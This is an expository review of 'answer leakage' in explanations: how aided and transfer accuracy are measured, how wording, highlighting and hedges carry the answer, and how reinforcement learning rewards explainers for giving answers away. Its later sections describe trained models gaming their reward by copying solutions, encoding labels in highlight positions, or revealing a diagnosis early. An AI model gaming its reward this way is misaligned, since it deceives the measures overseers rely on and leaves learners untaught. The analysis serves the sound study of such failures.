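# Explanations that leak answers instead of teaching reusable decision rules

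## Giving the answer and teaching the rule

Answer leakage is a rise in a reader's accuracy that comes from an explanation giving away the answer to the question at hand, whatever reasoning the explanation contains. It can occur wherever one party explains and another then decides, such as between a tutor and a pupil or a fact-checking program and an editor. Researchers commonly judge an explanation by whether its readers decide more questions correctly with it than without it. But readers can score higher either because they learned how to settle questions of that kind or because they only found out the answer to this one.

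These terms help distinguish giving the answer from teaching the rule. The *explainer* is the person or model that produces the explanation, and the *recipient* is the person or model that reads it and then decides; many papers call them teacher and student. The *label* is the correct answer to one item. In some studies, recipients predict what a model will output, and the label is that output even when the model is wrong. A *cue* is any feature of an explanation from which the recipient can read off the label, such as an outright verdict, a telltale hedge, or a habit of highlighting certain words. *Aided accuracy* is the recipient's accuracy on items whose explanations are in view. *Transfer accuracy* is the recipient's accuracy on new items with no explanation in view, after seeing explanations of other items.

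In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) use graduate admissions to illustrate the problem. An applicant studies earlier applicants' files and the committee's decisions on them to predict how the committee will treat future files. Suppose the committee attaches a note to one file that begins "We received far too many applications". Anyone can guess from the note that the applicant was rejected, but the file already records that decision, and the note doesn't help predict the next one.

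### What an explanation can supply

Besides a cue, an explanation can supply *item-specific evidence*, a fact about the present case that bears on its answer but teaches little about other cases. It can also supply a *reusable decision rule*, a method or criterion that the recipient can apply to new cases without the explainer's help.

All of these occur in ordinary conversation with an AI assistant. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had adults play the end of an Othello game with a chat assistant available and classified its replies. Some replies named the best move ("I'd play a7"), which is the label itself. Some reported the state of the board, such as which squares were occupied and which moves were legal. Others stated a principle that applies to other positions too, such as that a corner is almost always worth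 taking because the opponent can never flip it. Of 616 replies, 41% named a move, 39% reported the board and 60% stated a principle. The shares total more than 100% because replies often did more than one of these things.

Good evidence can give the answer away, just as a cue can. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) discusses a program that says whether a maze has a way out and highlights the path. The highlighted path reveals that the answer is yes at least as plainly as the word "yes" would. But following a cue means trusting the explainer, while a recipient who traces the path can see that it works without trusting the program. Fok compares this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Searching a maze takes a long time, while checking a path takes time proportional to its length. If the path runs through a wall, the recipient knows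 that this path fails, but not whether another exists. The recipient learns little from either a cue or evidence about how to solve the next maze.

Research on explainable AI also separates *local* explanations, which concern a single recommendation, from *global* ones, which describe a whole model. An explanation's scope doesn't determine whether the recipient learns a rule, because a comment on one case can demonstrate a method that works on many others, while a diagram of an entire model may teach nothing usable.

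### One hundred expense claims

In this invented example, a company employs a reader to sort 100 expense claims into sound and bad. Without help, the reader gets 60 right. The company then tries three explainers, each with a new reader of the same skill. All the readers learn the correct verdict on each claim after deciding it. Each then judges 100 new claims without explanations.

Explainer A writes a paragraph of general remarks on every claim. The paragraph ends with "clearly in order" when A thinks the claim is sound and "appears in order" when A thinks it is bad. A is right about 95 claims. The reader notices the doubt in "appears" and follows it every time, so the reader also gets 95 right. On new claims without the phrase, the reader again gets only 60 right.

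Explainer B shows the reader how to compare the invoice date with the approval date, since the company does not pay for anything bought before approval. The comparison takes work and misses claims that are bad for other reasons, so the reader gets 85 right. On new claims, the reader makes the same comparison unprompted and gets 80 right.

Explainer C looks for what the reader is likely to overlook in each claim. On one claim, C points out that an invoice duplicates another in the same file, and on others C points out different oddities. The reader gets 90 right with this help, but only 62 on new claims. The reader may have picked up the habit of looking for duplicates, which few of the new claims contain.

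| Explainer | What the recipient gets | Aided accuracy | Accuracy on new claims | Aided gain | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claims and verdicts only | 60 | 60 | – | – |
| A | A telltale phrase | 95 | 60 | 35 | 0 |
| B | A way to compare dates | 85 | 80 | 25 | 20 |
| C | An overlooked fact | 90 | 62 | 30 | 2 |

A company that ranks explainers by aided accuracy would put A first, C second and B last, the reverse of their order on new claims. Training that rewards a model for its recipients' aided accuracy also favours A.

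### The two gains and their controls

The gains in the table are differences, and each needs its own comparison without explanations. For the aided gain, the comparison is the same items with the explanation removed:

$$G_{\text{aided}} = \text{Acc}(\text{items with explanations}) - \text{Acc}(\text{same items alone})$$

For A, this difference is 95 − 60 = 35 points. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use it in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* when measuring how well explanations help an observer predict a model's output. They subtract the second term because an observer can often guess the output from the question alone, and those guesses shouldn't count toward the explanation's score.

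The transfer gain compares two recipients who have both had practice:

$$G_{\text{transfer}} = \text{Acc}(\text{new items} \mid \text{practice with explanations}) - \text{Acc}(\text{new items} \mid \text{practice without them})$$

For B this is 80 − 60 = 20 points. In their comparison, Pruthi and colleagues train one student model on examples with the teacher's outputs and explanations, and a control student on the same examples and outputs without explanations. They then test both on unseen examples without explanations.

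It would be simpler to compare each recipient's score before and after, but people improve with practice, and a before-and-after comparison credits the explainer with that improvement. How large the error can be is visible in an experiment by Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Their participants put six objects in order according to five logical constraints, first alone, then in a middle phase in which some of them could ask for help, then alone again. Participants who could ask for help cheaply placed 1.32 more objects correctly per minute at the end than at the start. That looks like successful teaching until one sees the group without any help, which improved by 1.95. Measured against that group, the transfer gain is negative, at −0.63. (The evidence for a real difference is weak, since it passes only a one-sided test at the 10% level.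 But there is certainly no sign of the benefit that the before-and-after figure suggests.)

Li and colleagues measured both gains in one group of Othello players. They had 111 people play a first puzzle with the assistant and two related puzzles without it, while a baseline group of 100 played all three alone. On the first puzzle, players with the assistant averaged 27.26 discs and the baseline group averaged 21.52, an aided gain of 5.74 discs. On the later puzzles, the difference between the groups was 0.25 discs (95% confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09). Among the players who had the assistant, those who did better with it tended to do somewhat worse without it (a correlation of −0.307), at least in this game and on the same day.

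### What the transfer gain leaves open

We cannot infer from a low transfer gain that the explainer gave the answer away, or from a high one that it taught something.

A low transfer gain proves little about an explanation. C's gain of 2 points is hard to distinguish from A's zero, yet C gives its reader a real reason to reject the claim, which the reader can confirm by opening the file. C's gain is low because the problem it found doesn't recur in new claims. B's gain would also fall to zero, with the same explanations, if no new claim had a problem with its dates or if the reader already knew the dating rule.

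A low gain can also mean that the experiment was too small to detect learning. Pruthi and colleagues tested their method on thirty crowdworkers, split into three cohorts. Each worker read 40 film reviews with words highlighted as explanations of a model's verdict, then guessed the model's verdict on 20 more reviews. Workers who had seen highlights from two established methods scored 68% and 69%, while those who had seen randomly chosen highlights scored 75%. Individual scores varied so much that no difference between cohorts was statistically significant, and a null result from a study like this is almost no evidence about the quality of the explanations.

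The simplest reason a high gain cannot rule out leakage is that an explanation may contain both a lesson and a leak. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) build such cases on purpose in *RORA*. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human-written explanation gives the relevant facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. They then add the sentence "The answer is True," which leaks the label but leaves the facts unchanged. They propose treating every explanation as a leaking part plus a remainder, and crediting it only with what the remainder adds to the question. They admit that this is hard to do because the two parts are usually entangled in ordinary prose.

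In the expense office, suppose B adopts A's two phrases and keeps the lesson about dates. Aided accuracy might rise 11 points to 96. A reader who still works through the dates will score 80 on new claims, as before, so the transfer gain stays at 20 points and doesn't show that the rise in aided accuracy came from the phrases.

Leaked labels can produce a transfer gain by themselves. Suppose the company stops telling its readers the correct verdicts. A's phrases are then the only source of verdicts, and a bright reader who has 100 claims sorted into good and bad might work out the dating rule without being taught it. If that reader were compared with one who got neither phrases nor verdicts, A would appear to teach well. The control recipient in the formula must therefore see the labels too, so that an explanation that only restates the verdict adds nothing.

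An explanation can leak its answer and still be a good explanation. Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if a model can predict the label from the explanation alone. By that standard, about 85% of the human-written explanations leak in CoS-E, a dataset of commonsense questions, and about 97% in e-SNLI, a dataset about how one sentence relates to another. People usually explain an answer by arguing for it, and a clear argument lets the reader guess its conclusion. The important question is how much of the gain in accuracy comes from the cue rather than the content, and separating A, B and C on that point requires tests designed to measure it.

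### When the answer is all the recipient needs

Sometimes the recipient has only one decision to make and doesn't want to learn how to make the next. A verdict helps an employee who wants to know whether to resubmit a claim tonight, and it helps more with a duplicate invoice attached, but that employee doesn't want to be taught about approval dates. The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) cites psychological research in which the learner's goals determined what counted as a good explanation. Fok likewise limits the argument about mazes to people deciding individual cases, excluding those who want to debug or audit the model.

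Recipients don't always want what would help them later, though. One Othello player in the study by Li and colleagues never asked for a move and lost the first puzzle with 19 of 64 discs. The player then averaged 36 discs on the later puzzles, which tied for the best result in the study, but rated the assistant unhelpful because it kept recommending things to think about when the player also wanted to know the best move. This is one person, picked as an extreme case, and nothing shows that withholding moves caused the later success. Still, it is a reason not to measure teaching by satisfaction.

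Giving people the answer can keep them from learning. In the ordering puzzles of Wu and colleagues, each press of the help button revealed the correct place of one randomly chosen object, without any reasoning. Predictions based on work in the middle phase overestimated how well button users would later do alone by an average of 0.22 objects per minute, and underestimated non-users by 0.15. Participants chose whether to press the button, so it may not have caused all of the discrepancy. But an employer or teacher who judged skill from the aided work would have made the same mistake.

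Giving the answer also defeats the purpose when the reader's job is to check the explainer. A's reader has the best score in the office, 95, but gets the same five claims wrong as A and so catches none of A's mistakes. B's reader makes more mistakes but can judge a claim without relying on B's opinion of it.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured this effect at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate, and showed different groups different parts of a fact-checking program's output. The comparison used 280 sentences on which the program had little confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. One group saw the search results and quoted passages but not the program's verdict. When the verdict was correct, this group scored 79.3%, against 71.3% for people working unaided. When it was wrong, the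 group scored 64.0%, against 61.5% unaided, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Another group also saw the program's reasoning and verdicts. They scored 86% when the program was right, but significantly lower than the unaided group when the program was wrong.

In a later round, with raters who had had more practice, evidence alone no longer improved accuracy, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores pushed it below the unaided level. On sentences the program got wrong, the verdict significantly lowered accuracy only when it was shown with reasoning or a confidence score.

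## How wording, selection and confidence carry the answer

An explainer can give the answer away by stating it, by using phrases associated with one answer, by choosing what to highlight, or by sounding more or less sure. A single paragraph may do all four, but the recipient needs to know different things to use each. Anyone can follow a stated answer, but they have to work out what a pattern of highlighting means before it helps them.

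### A stated or paraphrased verdict

Many explanations contain the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had language models explain their answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions. For a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the explanation opens with "The answer is [A] Velocity" and closes by repeating it. The sentences in between explain that objects which stick together move off with a common velocity. A recipient can pick A without following the physics. Deleting the first and last sentences wouldn't help much, because the remark about a common velocity points to option A just as clearly.

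A recipient who follows the explainer's verdict is about as accurate as the explainer. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's option in 82% of responses. They scored 51% with a model that scored 52%, and 45% with a model that scored 47%. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so the verdict was more useful to them than anything else they were shown.

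### Phrases that go with one answer

A phrase can identify the answer without stating it. People recognize the admissions committee's "far too many applications" as a rejection because they know the phrase from other letters. Explainer A's "appears in order" is a private habit, so a reader has to discover its meaning by comparing A's notes with the verdicts that follow. Sentence patterns can also reveal the answer. If A opened with "Although" whenever a claim was bad, the reader could identify bad claims from the first word but would learn only how A writes.

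Such phrases tend to appear together. Steyvers and colleagues instructed models to say they were unsure in some explanations. The models did so in the opening sentence, as intended, but often added remarks further down, such as "further research may be required to confirm this". Someone who deleted every opening sentence could probably still have identified many of the explanations that expressed doubt.

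### Selection and position

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the most common kind of highlighting, in which a program scores every word for its importance to the model's output. The reader sees the highest-scoring words marked.

The words chosen for an explanation can reveal the output. One film review in the paper by Pruthi and colleagues quotes newspaper critics who found the film "unfunny and dreadfully boring", then disagrees with them. Human annotators marked "they couldn't be more wrong" and "this is one to see", and anyone who reads only those words will guess that the review is favourable. If they had marked the critics' opinion instead, the same reader would have guessed the opposite. The annotators' highlights are also good evidence, because they show the reviewer's own view of the film. But a reader can use them without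 noticing why the reviewer's words count for more than the critics', which is what would help with the next review.

The position of highlighted words can reveal a model's output regardless of what the words mean. Pruthi and colleagues deliberately built such a code. They highlighted the first *k*% of a review's words when the model classed it as positive and the next *k*% when the model classed it as negative. With *k* = 10 and a 200-word review, highlights on words 1 to 20 mean "positive" and highlights on words 21 to 40 mean "negative". A recipient who knows the code can check whether the first word is highlighted without understanding the language of the review. The smallest version highlights only the first word for one output and only the second for the other, which conveys the one bit that a two-way decision requires. The code did not reliably help student models once the highlights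 were removed.

People who see highlights this arbitrary have little reason to suspect a code, because highlights from established methods often look arbitrary too. Pruthi and colleagues compared the top tenth of words chosen by seven such methods on the same kind of task. The overlap between any two methods ranged from 11% to 49%, where random choice gives 10%.

Sun counts an explanation as useful if it helps people reach their goal, for instance by making their decisions more accurate. Highlights placed by a fixed position code would meet that standard for any reader who knew the code. But Sun also requires an explanation to reflect how the model actually reached its output, and these highlights do not.

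### Hedges, certainty and length

A confidence signal normally affects how far the recipient trusts a verdict. Suppose an explainer is right half the time and hedges exactly when it is wrong. On yes/no questions, a recipient who knows nothing about the subject can get everything right by reversing every hedged answer. On questions with four options, the same recipient learns only that the hedged answer is wrong, and guessing among the other three gives an overall score of about 67% (half the questions, plus a third of the other half).

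Real confidence signals are much less informative than this, and people also respond to features that carry no information at all. Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people judge how likely a model's answer was to be right, each on 40 questions, with only the question and the model's explanation to go on. The researchers compared these judgements with the probability that the model itself assigned to its answer, which the participants never saw. Their measure of how well each separates right answers from wrong ones is the AUC:

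$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{confidence in a random right answer} > \text{confidence in a random wrong answer})$$

Guessing scores 0.5, and perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones scores 1. The models' probabilities scored between 0.746 and 0.781, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.589 and 0.602. The probabilities held a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but readers got very little of it from the explanations.

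In a second experiment, 179 of the participants read explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each came in a long version (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short version (24 to 34 words) and a version of about 9 words with only the hedge and the answer. The researchers spread the versions evenly over the questions, so neither the hedge nor the length indicated whether the answer was right. Readers' confidence still followed the hedges closely, and it also rose with length. Longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for the long version and 0.57 for the shortest). With the GPT-3.5 model, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did not do reliably better (0.600 against 0.579).

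The researchers made length uninformative here. If an explainer wrote more whenever the answer was "yes", length would be as usable a cue as any phrase, and a recipient could infer the answer without reading the explanation.

Hedges can also raise readers' accuracy even when they don't indicate which answers are wrong. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes/no medical questions and let them search the web. Three of the four groups also saw an AI system's answers, four of which were right. One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. In the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

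| What participants saw | Same answer as the AI | Accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

(The researchers estimated the columns with separate statistical models, so the last two do not average exactly to the overall accuracy.)

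Plain answers greatly reduced people's accuracy when the answers were wrong. First-person hedges recovered most of the lost accuracy, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges was not statistically significant. The hedges appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so they could not have shown people which answers to reject. They seem to have made people more careful in general. Participants in the first-person group reported relying on their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Even on wrong answers without a hedge, this group scored 43.6%, about ten points above the group that saw only plain answers. Caution helped because the AI system was wrong half the time and people did well by searching for themselves. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the same caution would help much less.

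*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 192 people, but with uncertainty estimates from the model itself. These appeared as a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words. Accuracy was 65.7% with no uncertainty display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one, and none of the differences was significant. Shading the doubtful words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, whereas a warning should have lowered it, since half the answers were wrong. With scores for each reasoning step, people searched the web on 24.7% of questions, down from 34.2%. The experiment used common ways of estimating uncertainty and did not select cases where the estimates were good. Better estimates might have helped, but people are more likely to see the kind tested here.

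### The case for confidence signals

A confidence signal is usually meant to help people decide when to rely on an answer, and it does this well when it tracks correctness. Suppose an explainer answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It hedges on 16 of its 20 wrong answers and also on 16 of its right ones. The recipient, working alone, would get 75% right on hedged and unhedged questions alike. The recipient accepts the 68 unhedged answers, of which 64 are right, and works through the 32 hedged questions alone, getting 24 right. Together they get 88 right, more than either would separately. Without the hedges, the recipient wouldn't know which questions to work through.

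Steyvers and colleagues found support for part of this. They returned to the data from their second experiment and kept only the judgements in which the hedge happened to match the model's own probability. In that subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and people separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers of ordinary explanations did. Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They had better grounds for doubting some of the model's answers but didn't know enough to find the right ones. (This was a simulation by filtering, and no participant saw matched hedges throughout.)

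People can get better at judging when to rely on an explainer without learning to answer the questions themselves. If the explainer is away next week, the recipient in the example will score 75, because the hedges showed which questions needed work but not how to answer them. The recipient may have learned how to read this explainer, which is useful as long as the explainer is available. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people that suggests a more general skill of this kind. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Looking for contradictions is sensible with any explainer on any subject, but it doesn't help someone who has only the question and no explanation to check.

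A hedge may also track the label without expressing doubt. Explainer A may be certain that a claim is bad when it writes "appears in order". A newcomer who takes the phrase as a sign of doubt will open the file and check, while a reader who has learned what the phrase signals will mark the claim as bad and move on. Looking only at cases the explainer got right can distinguish the two kinds of hedge. A hedge that expresses doubt should appear there with both labels, unless one kind of case is harder to judge, whereas A's phrase appears only with bad claims.

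### When the explanation adds nothing to the verdict

An explanation may leak nothing usable to someone who has already seen the AI's answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with 27 master's students and visual pattern puzzles. The students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either a short text or a heatmap of the image regions that most affected the AI's output.

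The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they read its explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. On puzzles the AI got wrong, they scored 33.7% both before and after reading the explanation.

The study was small, and the researchers did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed. Their estimate of whether explanations work differently on right and wrong AI answers is too imprecise to be very useful (an odds ratio of 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.86). In a second study, of 100 people, they again found no significant difference between showing the AI's answer alone and adding text, a heatmap or probabilities. But with 20 people in each group, that study could have missed a moderate benefit.

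The same researchers got a very different result with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, and those who also saw its written explanation scored 72.5%, again with 20 people per group. The AI was right on 60% of the questions, so participants could not have reached 72.5% just by copying its answers, and the explanations must have supplied something more. On questions the AI got wrong, participants with explanations answered correctly 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer.

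The prompt asked the model for a sentence or two about every option, which may have given readers reasons to choose an option that the AI had rejected. If so, they were using evidence specific to that question. The two tasks also differed in the models, the explanations and many other ways, so Cohen and colleagues could not isolate the cause. They did not test whether participants later did better on LSAT questions when working alone.

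### Disclosure, habit and code

Cues get into explanations in different ways, and it is often impossible to tell from the text alone how a particular cue got there. Sometimes researchers ask for the answer to be stated. Steyvers and colleagues prompted models to repeat the answer in their ordinary explanations, and Kim and colleagues made every plain answer begin with "Yes" or "No". This kind of disclosure misleads nobody, and it is a problem only if someone later mistakes the recipients' accuracy for understanding.

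Other cues are habits that models pick up in training. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that publicly available models seldom expressed doubt, even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted the models to express their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. They also found that the human raters whose preferences developers use in training were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reward long, convincing explanations too. They also conjecture that a model sounds sure of an answer because, once it has written the answer, it produces whatever text fits it best.

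A model that habitually sounds sure misleads people more than it leaks answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, whatever the quality of the explanation. Readers can learn almost nothing about a particular answer from a number that barely changes. The problem has persisted since then. Cohen and colleagues report that ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the LSAT questions, and participants who saw those probabilities scored 47.0%, no better than with the answer alone.

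A code, by contrast, varies with the label and can arise during optimization without anyone planning it. Pruthi and colleagues wrote their position code by hand, but they note that several existing methods of producing explanations have the same fault. Suppose one program picks the words to highlight, another predicts the label from them, and both adjust to make the predictions more accurate. If early words happen to be highlighted slightly more often in positive reviews, the predicting program can start to use that difference, and the highlighting program can then improve the predictions by making it larger. The resulting code needn't resemble anything a person would write, and someone inspecting the highlights may see nothing wrong.

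## Why rewarding recipients' accuracy encourages giving the answer

Training can teach an explainer to state the answer, as well as to produce hidden codes. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. Suppose the reward for an explanation is aided accuracy, meaning the recipient's accuracy on the same question with the explanation in view. The easiest way to raise that reward is to state the answer.

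### One round of training

Imagine that an explainer writes eight explanations of one question. The recipient, who would get the question right 20% of the time alone, answers it several times after reading each. Two of the explanations state the answer. The recipient copies it and is always right, so each of these earns a reward of 1.0. The other six explain a method, which the recipient applies correctly 60% of the time, so each earns 0.6. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method in all the recent systems described below, compares each reward with the others in its group:

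$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The mean here is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so each explanation that states the answer scores +1.73 and each lesson scores −0.58. Training makes outputs with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, so it discourages the lessons even though each tripled the recipient's accuracy.

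Even if the six lessons raised the recipient's accuracy to 95%, they would still score −0.58, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them and the explanations that state the answer, leaving only its direction. As training continues, more of the eight explanations state the answer, until all of them do. Every reward then equals the mean, so training on the question no longer changes the explainer.

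Stating the answer is also easier to learn than teaching. It works the same way on every question, so the whole training set reinforces one habit, whereas a good lesson depends on the question and on what the recipient already knows. The reward doesn't depend on how the recipient does on the next question, so the explainer isn't penalized later for stating the answer instead of teaching.

This argument assumes that the explainer has the right answer and that the recipient adopts it. When the explainer has the wrong answer, a lesson may score higher than a stated answer. An explainer that can recognize such questions might learn to teach for those and give the answer for the rest. But researchers often show the explainer the correct solution, which removes this reason to teach.

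The problem has been known since at least 2020. Hase and colleagues gave an explainer and a simulated observer the shared objective of having the observer predict a model's output, and penalized explanations that merely restated that output. This improved leakage-adjusted scores only in some settings. Pruthi and colleagues warned that models trained to communicate this way could settle on a code as trivial as a full stop for positive examples and a comma for negative ones.

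In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to lead a group of simulated medical students to a diagnosis by asking them questions. In early experiments, the reward emphasized whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal it prematurely. The paper gives no figures for how often this happened. The final reward uses a judge model to score each reply on several criteria, including the quality of the tutor's questions, so a reply that gives away the diagnosis scores badly even if the diagnosis is right.

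Two other projects measured what happens with and without a remedy.

### Penalizing steps the recipient would not expect

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained an explainer, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, to write material for training other models. The explainer receives a maths or coding question and its correct solution, and has to write the reasoning that connects them.

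During the explainer's training, a fixed recipient model reads each explanation, and its predictions determine the reward. New recipients then train on about 17,000 of the explainer's explanations and are tested on other problems without seeing explanations. The reward therefore measures how much an explanation helps with the problem it explains, rather than the transfer accuracy measured in the final tests.

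The first part of the reward is

$$r^{\text{SS}} = \text{avg}\{\log \pi_s(s \mid t, q)\} + \alpha \min\{\log \pi_s(s \mid t, q)\}$$

where *q* is the question, *t* the explanation and *s* the correct solution. The recipient model, $\pi_s$, assigns a probability to each token of the solution (a token is a word or part of a word). The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities and adds a small multiple (α = 0.01) of the lowest one. In words, it measures how strongly the recipient expects the correct solution after reading the explanation. The highest possible value is zero, when the recipient is certain of every token. An explainer can get close to that by copying the solution into the explanation, because language models tend to repeat text they have just read.

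The second part measures how unexpected the explanation itself is:

$$r^{\text{KL}} = \text{avg}\{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta(t \mid s, q) \,\|\, \pi_s(t \mid q))\} + \alpha \max\{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta(t \mid s, q) \,\|\, \pi_s(t \mid q))\}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they differ. At each token of the explanation, the formula compares the predictions of the explainer, $\pi_\theta$, which has seen the solution, with those of the recipient, which has seen only the question and the explanation so far. A large divergence marks a step that makes sense mainly to someone who already knows the solution. The full reward subtracts this part with a weight of λ = 3:

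$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}$$

One of their example questions asks for the range of the function $x^4 + 4x^2 + 4$ when *x* is zero or more. The answer is every number from 4 upwards. An explanation that opens with this answer would probably surprise a recipient who has read only the question. Another explanation could first show that the function grows as *x* grows and then work out its value at zero. The recipient might have taken those steps itself, and 4 would not be surprising after them.

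Some invented numbers show how the two parts trade off. Suppose that after an ordinary explanation the recipient gives each token of the solution a probability of 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69. Copying the solution raises the probability to 0.99, whose logarithm is −0.01, so copying gains 0.68. With λ = 3, copying stops paying if it raises the average divergence by more than 0.68 ÷ 3, or about 0.23. (This ignores the two small α terms.)

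Cetin and colleagues tested the second part by training a new explainer without it, and that explainer learned to repeat the solution. They then trained recipients on each explainer's output and compared the recipients on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), MATH 500 (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| What the recipient trained on | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
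|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| Explanations, full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Explanations, no divergence penalty | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| Explanations, no minimum or maximum terms | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |

Without the penalty, the explanations left recipients with lower scores than no training at all. The strongest evidence is from MATH 500, where scores fell by 10.4 points, or 52 problems. The drop on AIME from 10.0% to 6.7% is weaker evidence because it is a difference of one problem out of 30, and each recipient had only one attempt at each problem.

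It is less clear why these explanations did harm. One copied solution, to a problem about how many sheets are needed to print *N* pages on both sides, gave the recipient a usable rule. It contains a correct formula (add 1 to *N*, then halve and round down) and a sound reason for it. But the copied explanations were much shorter than the others. Recipients trained on them may have learned to write a finished solution at once instead of working towards it, which would hurt them on hard problems. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of copying from the effect of brevity.

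The minimum and maximum terms prevent another shortcut, which is padding the explanation. Suppose a 100-token explanation contains one leap with a divergence of 10 and is otherwise completely predictable. Its average divergence is 0.1. Adding 100 tokens of obvious remarks halves the average to 0.05 without removing the leap. The maximum term adds 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 at either length, so padding removes only part of the penalty. The explainer trained without these terms wrote repetitive explanations almost twice as long as DeepSeek-R1's. Its recipients still averaged 47.4, so padding did far less damage than copying.

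There is also some evidence that the full reward generally reflects how well explanations teach. Cetin and colleagues sampled 16 explanations of every question from their explainer before reinforcement learning, ranked them by reward, and trained one recipient on each rank. Recipients trained on higher-ranked explanations did better on the tests, with a correlation above 0.89. But the explainer had not yet been trained to increase the reward, and a measure that works well on ordinary explanations can stop working once a model optimizes for it. The results with the full reward suggest that this did not seriously affect training here.

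### Penalizing conversations that give the answer away

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to act as the explainer in a tutoring conversation. The tutor discusses a maths problem for up to 16 turns with the recipient, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The recipient then writes eight solutions with the conversation still in its context. The tutor is given the problem but not its solution, and is instructed never to reveal the answer.

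The reward for a whole conversation is

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of the eight solutions with the right final answer. A third model acts as judge. It reads the conversation twice looking for leaked answers and twice looking at style, such as whether the tutor does most of the talking. If all four verdicts are favourable, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 and the tutor keeps the full success reward. Otherwise $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 0 and the tutor loses the penalty λ.

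In the earlier example, telling brings a success rate of 1.0 and teaching brings 0.6. If the judge makes no mistakes, telling scores 1.0 − λ and teaching scores 0.6, so teaching scores higher only if the penalty λ is greater than 0.4. On a harder problem, where teaching succeeds 10% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 0.9. A penalty of 0.5 would therefore favor teaching only on problems where it works more than half the time. Any penalty above 1 should favor teaching on every problem.

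A judge that makes mistakes raises the threshold. Suppose it rejects a share *d* of the conversations that tell and wrongly rejects a share *f* of those that teach. On average, telling earns 1.0 − *d*λ and teaching earns 0.6 − *f*λ, so for any judge that rejects telling more often than teaching, teaching wins when

$$\lambda > \frac{0.4}{d - f}$$

With *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.67. The actual training also adds 0.1 to the reward when the tutor ends the conversation before the turn limit, which slightly favours telling if telling takes fewer turns.

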